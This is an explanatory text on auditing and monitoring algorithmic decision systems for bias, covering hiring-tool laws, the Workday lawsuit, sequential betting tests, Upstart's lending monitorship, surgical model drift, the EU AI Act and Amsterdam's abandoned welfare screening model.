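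*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, or to use postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. New York City's law instead requires an audit and does not forbid any result. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but no audits. It lets courts consider an employer's efforts to test for bias when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to test and keep the results.

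### The Workday lawsuit

Lawsuits can cover vendors and protected attributes that Local Law 144 does not. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a black man over 40, sued Workday, a large supplier of hiring software. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform without success, and alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its tools. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

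Neither ruling decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. An audit under the New York law could not have settled the age claim either, because it would contain no figures on age. In a lawsuit, a plaintiff can ask the court to order a vendor to produce records that the vendor would refuse to give an auditor. But a lawsuit takes years, and someone must already suspect discrimination to bring one.

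### Which audits lead to change

The law's sponsors hoped that publicity would push employers towards fairer tools. In *AI Auditing* (2024), Abeba Birhane and colleagues surveyed AI audits by regulators, journalists, academics, law firms and consultants, and concluded that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. Much depended on how the auditors designed their work and on the institutions around it.

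Audits described earlier suggest that an audit is more likely to lead to improvements when the company responsible can change the system and the audit identifies what to change. The 2018 face analysis audit named companies that could retrain their own products, and the study of the health care tool identified a target label that the developer could replace. Under Local Law 144, the employer publishes the audit but usually cannot change the vendor's model, and an impact ratio doesn't show what to change.

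Job applicants are supposed to add pressure by avoiding employers with bad results, but to do this they have to find and understand the audits. The students in the study by Wright and colleagues clicked through an average of 19 pages looking for an audit, and less than a third of the documents they thought might be audits actually were. An applicant who found a low ratio still wouldn't know whether a human recruiter would be fairer.

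The law still has a reasonable defence. Wright and colleagues think its most promising effect is to make employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One employer told them it had chosen not to use such tools for jobs in New York. One auditor compared clients' reactions to "the stages of grief", from insisting that they must have supplied the wrong data to accepting the result. Another said some clients had become more willing to share data once the first results revealed a problem.

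These accounts describe how companies reacted, and none shows that disparities fell. An employer that stops using hiring software will have no algorithmic disparity to report, but its recruiters may produce a larger disparity that nobody measures.

Published audits can also supply evidence for lawsuits and let researchers compare a tool's results over time, but only if the audits remain available. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and could rarely tell whether a tool had changed in between. Employers often replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues saved copies themselves, and propose that future laws require employers to submit every audit to a public archive before using the tool.

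## Repeated auditing after deployment

Yearly audits like New York City's can hide a disparity that begins late in the year. Suppose the invented company invites 50% of men all year. It invites 50% of women for nine months, then only 30% after a software update in October. If applications arrive evenly, the company invites 45% of women over the year, and it can truthfully publish an impact ratio of 0.90 even though the ratio for the last three months was 0.60.

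With continuous monitoring, the company recalculates its figures as it makes decisions, so it could notice the change within weeks and return to the old version. But a yearly audit covers more people in each group, an outsider can do it, and by then the company knows more about how its hires have performed.

### A monitoring procedure

For the hiring tool, continuous monitoring could work as follows:

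1. The company logs every application with its date, score, cutoff, model version and the recruiter's decision, and later adds how well the person did the job. It stores applicants' sex and age separately, where recruiters can't see them.
2. It decides in advance which groups and measures to follow. These might be impact ratios by sex, by age and for women aged 46 to 55, false discovery rates among the people it hires, and false negative rates estimated from a few low-scoring applicants who get a work trial.
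3. It updates selection rates every week and error rates whenever performance reviews arrive. It also runs every comparison on each new version of the model before release.
4. It defines an alarm, such as an impact ratio below 0.9 combined with statistical evidence that chance doesn't explain the gap.
5. It names a manager who must investigate each alarm within ten working days and can suspend the tool. The manager records the decision and the reasons.

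In 2020 the CFPB set similar terms for Upstart, an online lending platform. Upstart had to notify the agency before making significant changes to its model, report changes in its customers and the model's performance, and test periodically for adverse impact and for accuracy by group. The last step of the procedure is the least settled. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists, among the unanswered questions for researchers and policymakers, whether and when a hospital should pause a tool because its fairness has changed.

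### False alarms from repeated tests

Suppose the company tests each week's applications separately at the 5% level. If the tool treats women and men alike and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

**1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%**

An auditor who tests every week could divide the 5% significance threshold by the 52 tests in a year, as they might when comparing many groups. This would lower the threshold for each test to about 0.1%. But if 400 women apply over the year, each test covers about eight of them and would miss almost any real gap at that threshold.

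The company could instead retest all the applications it has received so far. The results would then change little from week to week, but the chance of a false alarm over 52 tests would still be about 30% and would keep rising as long as testing continued.

### Testing by betting

Sequential tests solve this problem by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, however often the auditor checks the results. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents one such test, which works like a series of bets.

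Suppose a gambler suspects that the hiring tool favours men. She starts with $1. Before seeing each pair of decisions, one about a man and one about a woman, she bets 30% of her money that the man will do better.

| The tool's decisions | Her money |
|---|---|
| Invites the man, rejects the woman | Multiplied by 1.3 |
| Invites the woman, rejects the man | Multiplied by 0.7 |
| Treats both the same | Unchanged |

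In general, if λ is the share she stakes and Y is 1 for an invitation and 0 for a rejection,

**new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (Y for the man − Y for the woman)]**

A negative λ is a bet on the woman. If the tool invites women and men at the same rate, these bets gain nothing on average. By a theorem known as Ville's inequality, the chance that the auditor's money ever reaches $20 is then at most one in 20, or 5%, so she raises an alarm if it does. Because the theorem covers the whole series of bets, she can check after every pair and stop at any time.

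At the invented tool's selection rates of 50% and 35%, the gambler's money grows by about 2.3% per pair and typically reaches $20 after about 130 pairs. These figures assume a stake of 30%, which is the best stake for this gap, but a real auditor wouldn't know the gap. The method of Chugg and colleagues starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it after each result, so it needs more data. Halving the gap makes detection take at least four times as long.

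Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with conventional tests repeated on successive batches of credit, census and insurance data. The conventional tests raised far too many false alarms unless they were corrected, and the corrected versions were usually slower than the betting test. In one experiment, the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. Even the corrected tests then sometimes exceeded their permitted rate of false alarms, while the betting test stayed within its limit.

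The betting test still requires each person's group and, for error rates, the true outcome. If the company checks only some of its decisions, it must know, or estimate well, how likely each one was to be checked. The test can detect a gap that appears months after monitoring begins, but it is certain to do so only if the gap persists. It may miss a gap that closes after a few months.

Given enough decisions, the basic test will also raise an alarm over a trivial gap. An auditor can avoid this by setting a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points. The gambler then splits her money between two games, one for a gap in each direction, and the auditor raises an alarm if the money in either game grows 40-fold.

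An outsider who can only submit cases to a model can use sequential tests too. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), the auditor draws cases from a fixed pool one at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough. This saves queries and could reveal a change in the model, but not a change in who applies, because the pool is fixed.

### Ten years of drift in surgical models

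Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed disparities for much longer than most audits do, using records of 1.74 million operations at hospitals for US veterans. They trained three models on data from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, and tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They also ran a second version of each model, which they recalibrated whenever its predictions for patients overall became less reliable.

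The gap in accuracy between women and men widened in all three original models. Recalibration had mixed effects.

| Model | Accuracy gap without updates | Accuracy gap with updates |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | Widened | Stayed near its initial size |
| Death | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia | Widened | Widened about as much |

The accuracy figures overstate how well the models worked for women. In 2013 the models were 9 to 13 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, but accuracy depends mainly on patients without complications, who are the majority. Among patients who did have the complication, the readmission model's miss rate was 14 points higher for women than for men, and the pneumonia model's was 18 points higher.

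The original pneumonia model's risk estimates became less reliable for men but not for women, which narrowed the calibration gap between them. Recalibrating the model helped men more than women, which widened the gap again. A hospital that tracked only this gap would have judged the update harmful, even though it made the risk estimates more reliable.

The pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for black patients than for white patients. Updating the model helped both groups but did not close the gap. The readmission model's accuracy fell for everyone, while the gap between black and white patients stayed stable.

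The study is exploratory, since Davis and colleagues tested many trends without fully correcting for how many they tested, though they used a stricter significance level of 1%. They also built the models for the study and ran them on past records, so no doctor acted on the predictions. Even this large dataset was too small to follow some groups. It has about 290 operations per quarter on Native American patients, of whom only about three would die at the overall death rate of 1%, so the researchers compared only black and white patients.

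Drift can also be sudden. Davis and colleagues cite a model for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It issued 43% more alerts early in the coronavirus pandemic, and its users temporarily switched it off.

### Late outcomes, feedback and unexplained changes

The company knows the same day whom it invited, but may need a year to learn whether a new supervisor is any good. A lender may wait several years to learn whether a borrower repays. The latest error rates may therefore describe an older version of the model. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that auditors should estimate the risk that a system is breaking a fairness limit, including the uncertainty from late or missing outcomes, instead of relying on a fixed test.

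A system's decisions also affect the data used to retrain it. If a lender retrains its model only on the loans it made, the new model may repeat the old one's mistakes about applicants the lender rejected.

Feedback can make a disparity seem to shrink. In the earlier example of career breaks, the company invited 120 of 200 women without a break and 20 of 200 with one. Suppose half of the women with career breaks hear about these low odds and stop applying. The company would then invite 130 of 300 women, or 43%, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.70 to 0.87. The company would now pass the four-fifths rule, even though it used the same tool and invited ten fewer women.

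Monitoring would detect this improvement but not explain it, just as the Barcelona records show a gap narrowing over five years but not why. The company could narrow down the causes by running an old version of the model on the new applicants. If the old and current versions both gave a ratio of 0.87, a model update could not explain the improvement. Counting applications by group would show that fewer women had applied, but someone would still have to ask women why.

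### Monitoring the lender Upstart

Upstart's model uses conventional credit records and information such as where applicants studied to predict whether borrowers will default or repay early. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of colleges serving mainly black or Hispanic students were charged more than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this. That December, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) is the last of its four public reports.

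Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores. It grouped them by graduates' incomes instead, with an adjustment that gave minority-serving colleges the same average as the rest. Relman Colfax did not test whether this change reduced the disparity.

Upstart supplied the same estimates of each person's race and sex that it used in its own tests. Race was estimated with BISG, with each person counted fractionally across groups, and sex was estimated from first names. The monitor left out Native American and multiracial applicants because the estimates for them were too unreliable. It looked for a less discriminatory alternative if a group's approval ratio was below 0.90 and the gap was statistically significant. This threshold is stricter than the four-fifths rule because a lender can change an automated model and measure the effect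 more easily than an employer can redesign a hiring test.

In early 2021 the ratio was below 0.90 only for black applicants, and it was still below 0.90 a year later. Hispanic applicants went from an advantage to a disadvantage, although their ratio stayed above 0.90. That change could be due to a difference in method, because the monitor calculated the first figures and Upstart reported the second. Relman Colfax did not publish the exact ratios.

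The monitor also found that black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher interest rates, but the differences were below its threshold of 0.3 standard deviations. Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) therefore overstates this result by saying that the monitor found no pricing disparities. The tests covered only applicants who met at least one partner bank's own criteria. They also did not examine marketing, so they would miss people whom Upstart's advertising never reached.

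### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

The monitor found no single variable that was a close stand-in for race. It looked for a better model by trying many subsets of Upstart's variables and adjusting the training settings. It then measured each new model's prediction error and disparities. It would reject a model that created a significant new disparity for another group.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) concentrates on two candidates, called Model 2 and Model 4.

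| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval ratio for black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The profit estimates assume Upstart's existing model predicted repayment perfectly. The monitor knew this was false because its tests suggested the model overestimated defaults. It also could not count profits from people Upstart had wrongly rejected, because nobody knew whether they would have repaid. When the monitor compared only how well the models predicted default, Model 2 did about as well as the existing model.

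The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart replaced its own model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended a procedure for future updates instead. Safeguards for confidential data had made the testing much slower than an internal review would have been.

### The disagreement over accuracy

Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how much accuracy a lender should give up for a smaller disparity. The monitor measured how much the existing model's average error would vary across sets of test data. This standard error was 10 points, so the monitor accepted any alternative model whose average error was at most 10 points higher. Upstart instead tested the existing model and the alternative on the same data to see whether one was consistently more accurate.

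These methods can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the existing model's errors in five tests are 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130 points, and the alternative's are 95, 105, 115, 125 and 135. The existing model averages 110, with a standard error of 7, so the monitor would accept the alternative, which averages 115. But the alternative is 5 points worse in every test, so Upstart would reject it.

Upstart's method is better at showing which model is more accurate, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters. The monitor thought a court might well accept an alternative model that served the lender's needs about as well, but acknowledged that a court could demand equal accuracy. It warned that if lenders insist on equal accuracy, they will rarely adopt an alternative, and testing may become "window-dressing".

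The monitor's own rule has a weakness too. The monitor calculated that having 15 test results instead of five would shrink the tolerance from 10 points to about 5, although a given error would cost lenders just as much. Model 2 would have passed either way. Lenders could avoid this problem by deciding in advance how much profit they are willing to lose.

The monitor compared an older pair of models to see whether small differences last. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the period used for training, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The comparison is weak evidence because the monitor had used some of the later data to choose the alternative's variables.

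Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations. By March 2024 it was testing for disparities before every model update, and it searched for alternatives whenever a group had a significant approval gap and a ratio below 0.90. It generally planned to use its newest method of reducing disparities only when the ratio was below 0.80, citing the cost. The monitor did not verify how well that method works, and the final report doesn't show whether the gap for black applicants had narrowed.

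### Estimating alternatives with limited data

Relman Colfax could search for alternatives because Upstart gave it access to data and software. In a US employment case, the rejected applicant usually has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, without the employer's data or the money to train a large model. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cheaper way to prove that one exists.

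Their method estimates the lowest prediction error that a model of a given size can achieve at each level of disparity. Plotted on a graph, these estimates form a curve called a Pareto frontier. If the employer's model lies well above the curve, another model could have the same error with a smaller disparity, or the same disparity with less error. If it lies on the curve, reducing the disparity would increase the error.

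Tracing the curve directly would mean training many large models. Cen and colleagues derived a formula for how the curve changes with the size of the model and the amount of training data. The applicant's experts can train as few as seven small models, fit the formula to the results and extrapolate to the employer's model. They need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and the total amount of training data. A court might order an employer to hand over these items more readily than the model itself.

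Cen and colleagues have tested the formula only on synthetic data. It covers only one measure of disparity, the gap in selection rates, so it wouldn't show whether suitable women had been missed. It also wouldn't have settled the dispute over Upstart, because a court would still have had to decide how much extra error was acceptable.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will make some of this work compulsory for companies that supply high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit assessment. Article 10 requires them to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, and to take measures against any they find. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and to check that it still complies with the Act.

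These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the new date for systems used in employment, education and credit assessment is 2 December 2027. Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products.

The same amendment addresses missing data on race. A new Article 4a, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided they protect people's rights.

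Articles 10 and 72 set no minimum impact ratio, no list of groups to compare and no testing interval. The provider of a hiring tool will have to decide for itself whether to track outcomes for women aged 46 to 55, and how large a gap should trigger an investigation.

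## A case report: Amsterdam's welfare screening model

Amsterdam's Smart Check model picked out welfare applications that seemed to need an investigation. Between 2019 and 2023 the city consulted welfare recipients about the model, adjusted its training data and tested it for disparities before and during use. Dutch officials had good reason to be careful, because the national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The scandal brought down the government in 2021.

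Other public bodies had done much less testing. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to check whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The journalists found that the model was biased against women, parents and people whose first language wasn't Dutch.

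### The city's aims and the council's objections

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

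The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It also wanted to keep people out of debt, since recipients must repay any benefits they weren't entitled to. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

Smart Check used 15 features, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how each feature affects a score. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56, and an employee then decided whether an investigation was warranted.

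In late 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, after further meetings, the council advised the city to stop. It objected that using year of birth was discriminatory, that the public had too little control over such algorithms, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

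The developers removed age and some other variables but continued with the project. In its account on openresearch.amsterdam, the city treats this as a success for participation because the council identified variables that could discriminate. But the council could change only the technical requirements, not the decision to build the system, and it stopped taking part.

### Labels and the choice of a measure

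The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, in which staff had decided who was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label left room for subjective interpretation. If investigators had been quicker to find fault with migrants' paperwork, both the model and any test against these labels could share that bias.

For its main fairness measure, the city chose the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share:

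**false positive share = wrongly flagged people / everyone in the group**

The city reasoned that needless investigations harm people, so each group should bear an equal share of them. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it thought gave too much weight to the model's efficiency.

This measure is practical because an auditor can calculate it from the size of each group and the results of investigating the people flagged, without knowing who among the others had made errors. But equal shares can still leave innocent people with unequal risks of being flagged. If 60% of one group and 47% of another need investigating, and the model wrongly flags 15% of each whole group, it flags about 38% of the innocent people in the first group (15/40) and 28% in the second (15/53).

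### The first model's figures

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the model. The last two rows can be calculated from the others.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
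| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Base rate (calculated) | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| True positive rate (calculated) | 59.2% | 44.4% |

Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of the group that did not need investigating. For non-Dutch applicants this is 17.68/43.88, or 40.3%, so the base rate, the share that did need investigating, is 59.7%. Subtracting wrong flags from all flags leaves 35.36% of the group correctly flagged, and dividing that by the base rate gives the true positive rate.

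These numbers fit Chouldechova's identity, written here with the false discovery rate (FDR):

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR**

The calculation gives 44% for non-Dutch applicants (1.48 × 0.50 × 0.592) and 26% for Dutch applicants (0.89 × 0.66 × 0.444). These results agree with the published figures, which shows only that the published figures are consistent with one another.

The identity also shows how much the false positive rate depends on the base rate. If non-Dutch applicants kept their base rate but had the Dutch group's false discovery and true positive rates, their false positive rate would still be 43%. The base rates come from staff judgments, so the gap could reflect a real difference in how often applications contained errors, bias in those judgments, or both. The table can't distinguish between these explanations.

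Lighthouse Reports doesn't name the dataset behind the figures. They probably come from the test on the 2021–22 applications, because 17.68% is 29% higher than 13.70%, and Lighthouse Reports gives a 30% gap for that test. But the base rates look more like those of the training data, in which staff had labelled more than half the cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. Either way, the people in the dataset were probably not typical applicants.

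The disparities went beyond Dutch citizenship. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality at almost twice the rate of people with a Western one, and men at a rate 14% higher than women, even though its 15 features did not include nationality or sex.

### What reweighting changed

The developers then reweighted the training data by nationality. They gave more weight to Western applicants whom staff had labelled as worth investigating and less to non-Western applicants with that label. For applicants without the label, they did the reverse.

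Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The city's tests also suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed scrutiny. The disparity between men and women remained, and the developers had not tried to correct it.

The improvement came with a wider gap in false discovery rates and a wider gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children. The city had not included parenthood in its bias analysis. Lighthouse Reports considers such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. That overlooks the gains a more accurate model could bring, but reweighting adds no new information about applicants.

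Reweighting may work well when groups should receive positive predictions at equal rates and there is evidence that a model favours one group and neglects another. In other cases, the simulations in *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) suggest that it can also cause harm, mostly to small groups with high base rates, and that neither overall accuracy nor parity measures reveal this harm.

In Amsterdam, non-Dutch applicants had the higher base rate. If the new weights made the model miss more of their real errors, some would have received too much money and later had to repay it. The city had built the model partly to prevent such debts, but its fairness measure counted only wrong flags. Comparing false negative rates before and after reweighting would have shown whether the model was missing more of these errors.

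### The reversal in the pilot

In 2023 the city used the model on new applications, and this time a flag could have consequences. The disparities reversed, with the model 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

Chance could explain at least the gap between women and men. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025) reports that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408. These totals aren't broken down by sex, so the table assumes 791 women and 791 men. The table shows how the strength of the evidence depends on the number of wrong flags.

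| Wrong flags, out of 408 | Women wrongly flagged | Men wrongly flagged | Chance of a gap this large if the true rates were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 110 (13.9%) | 90 (11.4%) | 13% |
| 300 | 165 (20.9%) | 135 (17.1%) | 5% |
| 400 | 220 (27.8%) | 180 (22.8%) | 2% |

The first row may be the most realistic, since about half of ordinary investigations find nothing and Lighthouse Reports says the pilot's success rate was similar. In that row, the 95% confidence interval for women's risk of being wrongly flagged, compared with men's, runs from 6% lower to 58% higher. The gap would reach the usual 5% significance level only if about 315 of the 408 flags were wrong. The city also compared several attributes, which made it more likely that at least one would show a significant gap by chance.

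The same calculation does not rule out a serious disparity. The city would have needed about 5,500 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap in the first row. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, which at the pilot's pace would have brought the total to roughly that number. The pilot's gap by nationality would need a similar check before anyone could treat its size as a firm finding.

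### Threshold, applicants or labels

The model probably flagged so many people because its threshold was low. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, so the model would tend to score ordinary applications too high. Suppose the true share of such cases was 50% in the training data and 7% among applicants, and that investigation-worthy applications otherwise looked the same in both. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. Multiplying these by 0.07/0.93 to allow for the lower base rate gives odds of 0.096, so the model would have been flagging people who had about a 9% chance of needing an investigation.

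The true share among applicants is unknown, because the 7% is the share of beneficiaries that caseworkers flagged. Still, Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low and says the city could easily have raised it. Raising it would have reduced wrong flags, but the low threshold doesn't explain why the disparities changed direction.

Reweighting alone doesn't explain the change either. The reweighted model still disadvantaged men when the city tested it before the pilot, but it disadvantaged women during the pilot. If the city used the same version and threshold both times, something else must have changed.

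One possible explanation is that the pilot's applicants differed from the earlier ones, since more than a year passed between the last of the earlier applications and the start of the pilot. The city also appears to have used the earlier applications both to find the bias and to confirm that reweighting had removed it. If the correction suited those applicants partly by luck, it would look worse on new ones.

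The way staff judged the flagged applications may also explain the result. In the earlier test, experts knew their judgments would not affect the applicants. In the pilot, employees followed a checklist of six questions, one of them about the applicant's residence status. If that question led employees to confirm more flags for non-Dutch applicants, the model would appear to make fewer mistakes about those applicants even if its scores were no better. The city could have investigated this by having two employees judge the same applications separately, with nationality hidden from one of them where possible.

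The city gave the journalists results for the original and reweighted models on the training, pre-pilot and pilot data, so the two models can be compared on the same pilot applicants. If both models disadvantaged women and Dutch applicants, a change in applicants or judgments would be a more likely cause than reweighting.

### The caseworkers' own disparities

Amsterdam also measured disparities in the decisions of the caseworkers the model was meant to replace. Caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the same groups the model disadvantaged in the pilot. Before the pilot, the city claimed in the Algorithm Register entry *Researchworthiness* that its model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

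The pilot could not test that claim properly because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' initial screening. A better pilot would have randomly assigned half the applications to the model and half to caseworkers, then had the same investigators check a sample from each half, including unflagged applications. The city could then have compared the two on similar applicants in the same months.

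Accounts of the pilot's effectiveness also conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased while the chance of finding a problem barely changed. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the model performed better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Çapkurt also reports that it selected applications more effectively. The difference may depend on whether one counts all 408 of the model's flags or only the cases that employees passed on after using the checklist. Without a comparison group, none of these accounts gives strong evidence about how caseworkers would have done without the model.

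### Did the audit succeed or the design fail?

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The following April, council members agreed to end the project. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

The official reason was that the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. Çapkurt, a legal scholar and vice-chair of a city privacy commission consulted on the model, objects that nobody can ever rule out bias with certainty. In her view, the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable and how to minimise it. The calculation above supports her, since 1,582 applications would have been too few to prove that even a perfectly fair model was fair. But the city was deciding whether to expose people to intrusive investigations, so it could reasonably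 require strong evidence of fairness before continuing.

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* concludes that the system failed despite all the city's efforts. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) says that the model was not "fair beyond doubt". De Koning had seen the project as an experiment that the city would abandon if it didn't work. By that standard the audit succeeded, because officials checked for disparities and abandoned the project when they found them.

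Some critics thought the city should never have reached that stage. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought it was wrong to judge people by patterns in others' past behaviour. He also warned that reweighting by nationality might leave the model unfair to migrant women. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said the council had opposed the pilot partly because of possible discrimination. Applicants could opt out of the algorithm and nobody did, but this is weak evidence of approval because people who need welfare may fear that opting out will look suspicious.

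Readers can't use the published data to test de Zwart's warning about migrant women. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' code itself and returned totals for eight groups, each defined by a single attribute. The city also could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures and considers the results essentially the same. The large disparities in the first test are therefore more trustworthy than small differences between versions.

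Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that cancelling it meant returning to caseworkers, whose decisions also showed bias. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process was discriminatory and said the council had always thought so. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but by June 2025 had postponed publication several times.
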